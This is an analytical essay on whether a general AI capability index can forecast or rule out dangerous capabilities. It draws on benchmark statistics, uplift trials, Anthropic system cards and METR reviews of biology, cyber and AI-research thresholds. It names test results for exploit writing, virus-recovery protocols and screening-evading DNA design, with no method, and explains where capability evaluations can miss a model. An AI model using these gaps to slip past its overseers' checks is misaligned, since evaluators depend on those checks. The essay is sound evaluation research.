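| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Reasoning about images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest mathematics problems | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's, including Claude Opus 4 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five with the lowest scores were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. Burnham, who wrote the analysis, called the component "Claudiness".

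Burnham thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities. The company had concentrated on agentic coding, and that focus had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak, since the component is small and Epoch AI had to estimate many of the scores in the table. The component also describes the models of that time, and Anthropic could change its priorities.

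A similar division appears in Zhu's newer data. After the adjustment for release date, the agentic and professional benchmarks loaded mainly on one of the three factors, most of the knowledge and instruction-following tests on another, and hard physics problems on the third. The factors were strongly correlated, and Zhu treats the division as a hypothesis to test on new data.

The number of factors that researchers find also depends on the tests they include, because factor analysis can't detect an ability that no benchmark requires. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and that studies of AI models disagree about the number of factors partly because their tests lack this coverage.

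### Deep or contingent?

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a dominant general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving one does nothing for the others. Developers improve all of these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

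Real AI systems have resembled both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Burnham counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy investment in specialised training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would need that data less if general ability were enough. But they could be investing in it even if the resulting skills carry over well to other tasks.

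As a test, Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its questions have not leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. A high correlation would be evidence for the deep world, because developers would have had no reason to train for the benchmark.

The test is hard to carry out because only a model's developers know what it was trained on, so outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the unusual benchmarks people hear about may be the ones that correlate poorly with other benchmarks.

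In the contingent world, where developers have to add each skill deliberately, progress can still be fast for as long as they have the data, compute and money. But each improvement takes further investment, and developers are likely to neglect skills that no customer wants. Knowledge, at least, is partly contingent in this sense, because filtering hazardous biology out of the training data removed most of that knowledge without lowering general scores.

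### Does training on one skill improve others?

A more direct approach is to train a model on one skill and test it on the others. All its scores should rise in the deep world, but only the trained skill should improve in a fully contingent one.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Both models improved at mathematics, but their performance on other tasks often moved in opposite directions. On a task called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at coding, but not at every task.

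Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly changes which problem-solving strategies a model prefers. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before and after training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model gets better at other tasks that need the strategies that worked on the mathematics problems, and worse at tasks that need strategies the training made rarer. The effect also depends on which strategies the model preferred initially, which could be why Qwen and Gemma reacted so differently.

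Other experiments found more transfer. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning used only data from command-line terminals, but the model's predictions also improved for three other kinds of environment:

| Environment | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
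| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers conclude that the model learned general lessons, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had not been trained to predict environments before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what the task was, since it was the same in all four.

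Smaller Qwen3 models have produced mixed results. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with five training datasets produced strong transfer between domains in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), the same type of training had uneven effects on a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on other subjects was more likely to interfere with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that models trained only on mathematics made limited gains in other areas.

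Training by imitation transfers less reliably. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma to copy worked solutions to mathematics problems, it got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks and declined on many others. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better.

In these results, improving one skill can help or harm another, and the direction is hard to predict, which fits neither of Burnham's worlds. A model trained on mathematics alone can become less general, so the general factor among commercial models probably exists largely because developers train on many subjects at once.

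The experiments are limited evidence about the most advanced models because they used fairly small models and a single added stage of training on a narrow subject. They show little about how much different skills overlap after pretraining. Earlier studies of transfer also included little about multi-step agentic tasks, according to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026).

### The range of models

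The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models were tested, and a wider range of models produces a higher correlation. Epoch AI gives two examples from its own comparison. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which raises their correlations with other benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and models this similar are more likely to change rank from one benchmark to another.

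The size of this effect follows from the one-factor model, in which a scaled score is λf + e (the loading times general capability, plus whatever is specific to the benchmark). Suppose that a new sample has only a fraction u of the original spread (standard deviation) in general capability, while the spread of e stays the same. The correlation between general capability and the score becomes

λu / √(λ²u² + 1 − λ²)

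With a loading of 0.90, the results are:

| Spread of general capability | Correlation with the benchmark | Correlation between two such benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Nothing about the benchmarks or the underlying ability has changed. At 30% of the original spread, two benchmarks that once ranked models almost identically agree only slightly. The starting value is realistic, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. (The ECI is calculated from those benchmarks, which makes the correlations somewhat higher.)

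The correlation between two benchmarks can even change sign depending on which models are included. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a correlation of about 0.50 between the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR across 4,576 open models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188 of them. They attribute the reversal to model size. Larger models do better on both tests, which creates a positive correlation overall even if models in a narrower group tend to be good at one or the other.

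No single index could describe that group well. If two benchmarks have correlation ρ, the highest correlation that a weighted average of them can have with both is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

This is 0.87 when ρ is 0.50, but only 0.42 when ρ is −0.64. Sha and Zhao warn that the negative correlation is specific to the models they selected. It does not mean that mathematics and reasoning conflict in general.

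In Krakauer's data on four benchmarks, the first principal component (PC-1) explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer interprets this fall as growing specialisation, but the later models may have been closer together in general capability. It is hard to tell these explanations apart, especially with only eight, seven and four models in the three groups.

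### Consequences for frontier forecasts

Frontier models are close together in general capability, so the high correlations from wide samples don't apply to comparisons between them. Suppose scores on a dangerous-capability benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and the benchmark's loading on general capability is 0.90. A prediction from general capability will typically miss by 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or 8.7 points. If general capability varies only 30% as much among frontier models as across all models, it accounts for a standard deviation of 20 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 5.4 points, in their scores. Predicting the same average score for every frontier model would typically miss by about 10.3 points, and using their general capability only reduces that to 8.7.

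Backtests on a wide range of models can hide this weakness, as the high R² between the ECI and METR's time horizons did. A method's RMSE on frontier models is a better measure of its accuracy at the frontier, because a high R² may mostly reflect the easy distinction between old and new models.

Zhu recommends that buyers choosing between current models compare those released at about the same time, since a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects their release dates. This comparison also helps in assessing risk. If models from the same few months have similar general scores but very different scores on a hacking test, the general factor is a poor guide to which of them is dangerous.

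Forecasts of when the frontier will reach a given level are less vulnerable to this problem. General capability improves a lot over two or three years, and that improvement can be much larger than the differences between models released in the same month. But these forecasts assume that whatever made the scores rise together will continue. If the scores rose together mainly because developers invested in a broad range of skills, forecasts will be more reliable for skills they keep investing in than for those they ignore or deliberately suppress.

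## Whether one factor can stand in for a specialised dangerous capability

A developer or regulator could use a general factor to decide when to run detailed tests for a dangerous capability, to forecast when models will cross a danger threshold, or to rule out that a current model has the capability. These uses need different degrees of accuracy because mistakes have different consequences in each.

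If evaluators use the factor only to decide when to test for a dangerous capability, a false alarm wastes some money and experts' time. The factor can be inaccurate, provided it rarely stays flat while the capability rises. A forecast also requires the trend in the factor to continue and the link between factor and capability to hold for models that don't exist yet. Ruling a capability out is the most demanding use, because it requires near certainty that no model with a given general score has the capability. Even when predictions from the factor are accurate on average, one model can be far above the curve.

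### From a correlation to a date

Suppose that a specialised ability has a correlation of r with the general factor, and measure both in standard deviations across models:

specialised ability = r × general factor + residual

With a correlation of 0.90, the general factor explains 0.90², or 81%, of the variance in the specialised ability and leaves 19% unexplained. The typical residual is the square root of 0.19, or 0.44 standard deviations of the specialised ability.

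Suppose also that the frontier takes three years to rise by one standard deviation in general capability. The specialised ability then rises by 0.90 standard deviations in three years, or 0.30 a year. A model that is 0.44 standard deviations above the curve has the ability that a typical model will have about 1.5 years later. In general,

shift in the crossing date = T × √(1 − r²) / r

where T is the time the frontier takes to rise by one standard deviation.

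| Correlation | Variance unexplained | Typical residual | Shift in crossing date | Margin for a 5% risk | Margin for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.31 | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.44 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.70 | 51% | 0.71 | 3.1 years | 5.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.87 | 5.2 years | 8.5 years | 12.1 years |

The last two columns are for ruling a capability out, and assume that residuals follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.90, a frontier model has a 5% chance of having the capability 2.4 years before the average frontier model gets it. The chance falls to 1% at 3.4 years before. Evaluators can use the same margins to decide when to start testing. After that point, only a dedicated test can show whether a particular model is dangerous.

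The first model to cross the threshold matters more than the average one. If five companies have equally capable models with independent residuals, the best of the five will typically be 1.16 residual standard deviations above the curve. It will cross the threshold about 1.7 years before the average model if the correlation is 0.90, and about 3.6 years before it if the correlation is 0.70.

The three-year value of T is an assumption, and T has to come from the same sample of models as the correlation. In a sample with only 30% of the spread in general capability, a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.53. The standard deviation is also smaller, so the frontier rises by one standard deviation in 0.9 years instead of three, and the shift is still 1.5 years. Combining the correlation from the wide sample with T from the narrow one would give a shift of only five months.

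These figures do not include errors in the trend. However, a dedicated test of an existing model measures its residual, and a forecaster can correct for it if the developer's next model is likely to have a similar one. In more than one generation, for instance, Claude models had longer time horizons than their general capability predicted.

### The case for a stand-in

General scores are much cheaper and quicker to collect than the results of dedicated trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that large studies with human participants can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week.

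A combined score can also be less noisy than one small test. Cybench has 40 tasks. On a test of that size, a model that succeeds half the time will typically score 8 percentage points too high or too low by chance. That error corresponds to 4 points on the ECI if the test has the same slope as WeirdML. The published interval for Claude Fable 5's ECI implies a typical error of about 2 points.

But adding benchmarks of general capability can't remove the residual. Even a perfect measure of general capability would leave 0.44 standard deviations of uncertainty about the specialised ability, whereas a dedicated test improves with every task added. If scores on the 40-task test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, luck accounts for about 16% of their variance, and they correlate with the ability they measure at 0.92. That is slightly better than a general factor with a correlation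 of 0.90, as long as the test measures the right ability.

The small test loses this advantage when every model scores near zero. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its report on tests of the new model) describes a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, in a version of the browser without some of its usual defences. Nobody could have extrapolated that jump from a success rate near zero.

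A general index would have kept rising in the meantime, so it could have prompted more frequent testing, but it would not have predicted the date. Anthropic's general index had hardly sped up before Claude Mythos Preview, so a forecaster extending its trend would have expected such a model later.

Dangers that nobody has thought of have no dedicated tests, but an unusually large rise in general capability is a reason to start looking for them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks.

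### The case against

A developer can deliberately make a model more or less capable in a dangerous subject than its general scores predict. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data removed most of that knowledge without lowering general scores, and extra training on a dangerous subject could add knowledge without raising them. Supporters of using one factor can reply that large deviations should be uncommon among the leading companies' models, because those companies sell general-purpose models and train them broadly. This is a fair defence of forecasts for frontier models, but a poor one for ruling a capability out, because a smaller developer may specialise and an attacker can retrain an open model.

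Models also deviate from the curve without anyone intending it. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but the gap between them varied greatly between biology tests.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task for agents | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task for agents | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images (VCT) | 48% | 57% |
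| Critical failures, out of 18, in protocols that biologists wrote with the model's help | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Better | Worse |

The protocols in the fourth row were for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. A critical failure is an error that would ruin the whole procedure. In another trial, biologists planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Expert graders found the results consistent with those from earlier models.

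Some of the unevenness comes from the tests rather than the models. Scores on the second virology task were already close to the maximum, and the protocol trial had only 10 participants with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 with Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier group that used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with Claude Opus 4.6, but had four days for the task instead of three. Results still improved on most tests. A forecaster could have used general capability to predict that the model would be better at biology, but not how much better or at which tasks.

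A single factor does not fully capture practical skill. Anthropic cautions that this kind of virus work would be difficult even with a perfect protocol, and that the effect of tacit laboratory knowledge is hard to measure. A model may also do poorly only because nobody has connected it to the right software. Supporters can reply that a general index with many agentic benchmarks covers some skill with tools, but such an index still contains no laboratory work.

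The most basic objection is that developers define their thresholds by harm, and no benchmark score is equivalent to a harm. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1, applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Whether a model reaches a threshold depends on who is using it, what they could do without it and which step is stopping them.

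Dedicated tests have the same problem, though it is less severe. For Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and would have treated ratings of 4 from a third of the experts as a sign that CB-2 was plausible. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4. These cut-offs are judgements, but the ratings measure help with a weapon, which is much closer to what the thresholds describe than a score on mathematics and coding is.

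Different measures of harm can also diverge. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's later trials with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, nearly double the 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet the plans remained unworkable, and no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it.

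A forecast can go out of date even if capability develops as predicted, because developers revise their thresholds. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research.

### Four factors instead of one

An obvious compromise is to keep a few factors instead of one. In August 2026, researchers published a version of the Bayesian ECI with four abilities per model. Each benchmark has a difficulty, a minimum score for guessing and four positive loadings, one for each ability:

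expected score = minimum + (1 − minimum) × sigmoid(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θ values are the model's abilities, the a values are the benchmark's loadings on those abilities, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on it.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) |
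| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and GBAEval (long tasks) |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

Questions on hazardous biology and chemistry shared a factor with ordinary science questions instead of forming their own, which fits the high correlations between WMDP and general capability. A science factor may therefore be a good stand-in for written knowledge of these subjects. The table has no factor for laboratory skill or for helping an attacker, because no benchmark in the data measured either.

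The researchers also entered nine levels of human skill, from average people to committees of experts, as if they were models. These human scores were a major reason for adding factors. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, and a single scale can't represent both patterns.

The four-factor version predicted each score from all the others far better than a single factor did, by about 1,000 units (standard error 33). Some of that gain must come from the human scores, so it overstates how much the extra factors help distinguish between AI models.

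The fit also had only 6% of the possible scores to work with, about six per test-taker. Repeated runs at first produced different sets of factors, and they agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, runs with three factors disagreed.

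Comparisons with people show why it is hard to infer danger from a high factor score. The best model scored 88% on WMDP biology, where domain experts scored 61%, and 81% on WMDP chemistry, where they scored 43%. Every model since 2023 ranked above every human group on the science factor. The researchers attribute this to breadth of recall, since the tests reward knowing facts from across a whole field. Outscoring experts on this factor is a poor threshold for danger, because models did so years before Anthropic's experts found that Claude Mythos Preview's plans still had critical gaps.

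The agentic factor is closer to what an attacker would need. The best models were reaching the level of skilled generalists on this factor in August 2026, and the trend passed the level of committees of domain experts by mid-2027. But four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower, which would mean that models soon pass all of them. The two solutions fit the scores equally well.

The formula adds the abilities up, so it also assumes that great strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. A harmful project may need all of them at once, which a product of separate curves would describe better. The researchers tried that version, but the fit failed to converge.

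### Predicting uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues propose skipping the general factor and predicting the harm-related measure itself. They define uplift as the ratio

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

and suggest a regression on benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + …

Each domain would have its own benchmarks. Biology might use graduate-level exams and an instruction-following test, while cyber might use tests of general programming and exploit writing. A developer would use the regression to estimate the uplift from a minor new version, and would run human trials as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set limit.

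They have not fitted the regression, and their own review of published trials suggests how hard that would be. It lists these uplift ratios from Anthropic:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are only about a month of frontier progress apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so a regression on general capability alone would have predicted almost equal uplift. Measured uplift nevertheless rose substantially on both tasks. Uplift may depend on something the general factor misses, perhaps the skill at agentic work that sets Claude models apart. The rise could also be noise, because Anthropic had earlier reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the planning task, and the gap between that model's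 two trials was more than half the gap between the two models.

Two or three models per task are too few to estimate even two coefficients reliably. The ratio U is also infinite if people without AI score zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a special warning sign. A regression can't use infinite values, so it would have to predict the assisted score instead. Uplift also depends on the comparison group's tools. Anthropic measures it relative to the tools of 2023, because a group with today's search engines would already have some help from AI.

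Trials also have to use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on new data. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.50, which shifts the crossing date by 5.2 years in the earlier table. In their appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of only 0.25, which would leave 94% of the variance unexplained. A substitute that barely met either threshold would be much less informative than a general factor with a correlation of 0.90.

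### Does a specialised benchmark add anything?

A specialised benchmark can correlate strongly with a dangerous skill merely because both correlate with general capability. To find out whether it adds information, an analyst can compare two predictions of the skill, one from the general factor alone and one from the factor and the benchmark together. With two predictors, the share of variance explained is

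R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

Here a is the general factor's correlation with the skill, b is the benchmark's correlation with the skill, and c is the correlation between the factor and the benchmark. Suppose that a is 0.80 and c is 0.90:

| Benchmark's correlation with the skill | R², general factor alone | R², both | Models needed to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 64% | 64% | No gain |
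| 0.80 | 64% | 67% | About 80 |
| 0.90 | 64% | 81% | About 15 |

A benchmark with a correlation of 0.72 looks useful on its own but adds nothing. One with a correlation of 0.80 predicts the skill as well as the general factor does and still adds only three points. (The last column is for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.)

For this test, the analyst should leave the specialised benchmark out of the general factor, fit the forecasts with and without that benchmark to earlier models, and compare their errors on later ones. Comparing errors on the earlier models would nearly always favour the forecast with more coefficients. A specialised benchmark may also help only because it is one more measure of general capability. To check for this, the analyst can replace it with an unrelated benchmark of similar size and difficulty. If history questions improve the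 forecast of hacking ability as much as hacking questions do, the improvement doesn't come from anything specific to hacking.

Evaluators have to measure the target skill with something better than another written test, such as an expert-graded agentic task or an uplift trial. Cyber is the most promising field for this, because evaluators can run agents against simulated networks without recruiting participants. A specialised index can still have gaps. For example, Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI gives little weight to finding vulnerabilities, which an attacker has to do before writing an exploit.

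### Anthropic's general index

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks or models appear in both datasets, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable.

Anthropic used the index to look for a change of pace. It fitted two lines to its own frontier models, much as Ho and colleagues had done, and divided the later slope by the earlier one for each of three breakpoints. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the slopes from the card's chart:

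| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes between rows, so progress had been steady up to Claude Opus 4.6. The highest ratio depends almost entirely on one new model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose value was very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

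The index was relevant to one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. For this threshold, the general trend is close to what we want to measure, which it isn't for biology or cyber.

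Anthropic considers the index a way to rule out that the threshold has been reached. It reasons that if general progress has not accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it. This is sensible but not conclusive, since AI's contribution could be growing while something else, such as growth in computing power, slows down. In this case the index did show an acceleration, so it could not rule out that the threshold had been reached.

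Anthropic gave other reasons for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold. In interviews, staff attributed the identifiable gains to human research. The bend also reflected earlier models' contributions to Claude Mythos Preview, so it could not show what that model would contribute to its successors. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Its main reason was that, in everyday use, the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

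### Disagreement over the acceleration

METR later examined the same question with much more access. Its staff reviewed internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

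Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, so the index alone can't establish whether the pace of progress has doubled. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier values were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to more complex work.

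People have drawn different conclusions from the same data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR (2026) considered that model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

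Dedicated tests could not easily rule out this capability either. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It relied partly on the model being roughly on trend. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and background trends, with a few tests of its own. When the hardest available tasks no longer establish an upper limit, a general trend may be among the best evidence left, even though it is too imprecise to rule out the capability.

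### Biological and cyber decisions

Anthropic's decisions about biology and hacking still depended on evidence specific to those fields. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used expert ratings, trials with biologists and agentic virology tasks to judge CB-1 and CB-2, and set no AECI cut-off for either. Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its cyber abilities, which it had measured on real software as well as on benchmarks. Cybench was no longer informative because the model solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but that it failed against a simulated industrial control environment.

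The pattern continued in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The card covers the AECI trend under AI research, and biology through separate human trials and automated tests. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. A version without safeguards scored within the range for a harmful-manipulation threshold on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

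General capability does help determine how much new analysis a model needs. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a discussion of how a model changes the risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Claude Mythos Preview met this condition. Anthropic began its risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5 by noting that it was the most capable model the company had trained.

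The risk summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the judgement that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did not advance the company's frontier, but it still tested the model in several risk areas. This is a cautious use of general capability, because the dedicated tests would have gone ahead even if the ranking was wrong.

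### Other developers and regulators

Other developers' commitments also focus on particular harms. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Google's commitment to track whether its models help with "high impact cyber attacks". Neither commitment depends on a general capability score.

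Stelling and colleagues found that the 12 policies they assessed also concentrate on predefined categories such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The policies often describe thresholds with words like "severe" instead of measurable conditions. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. However good the capability factor is, a forecaster can't calculate when a model will cross a threshold that its developer hasn't defined in measurable terms.

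These definitions may matter in court. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish such policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear.

The forecasting requirement in the EU's Code of Practice concerns tiers of risk, so a rise in general capability does not trigger it by itself, though companies could use a general factor as one input to their forecasts. The AI Act deals more directly with general capability. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that exceeds the Act's compute threshold is only presumed to have them. A measure such as the ECI is better suited to comparing a model with the most advanced ones than to deciding whether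 it can help someone make a weapon.
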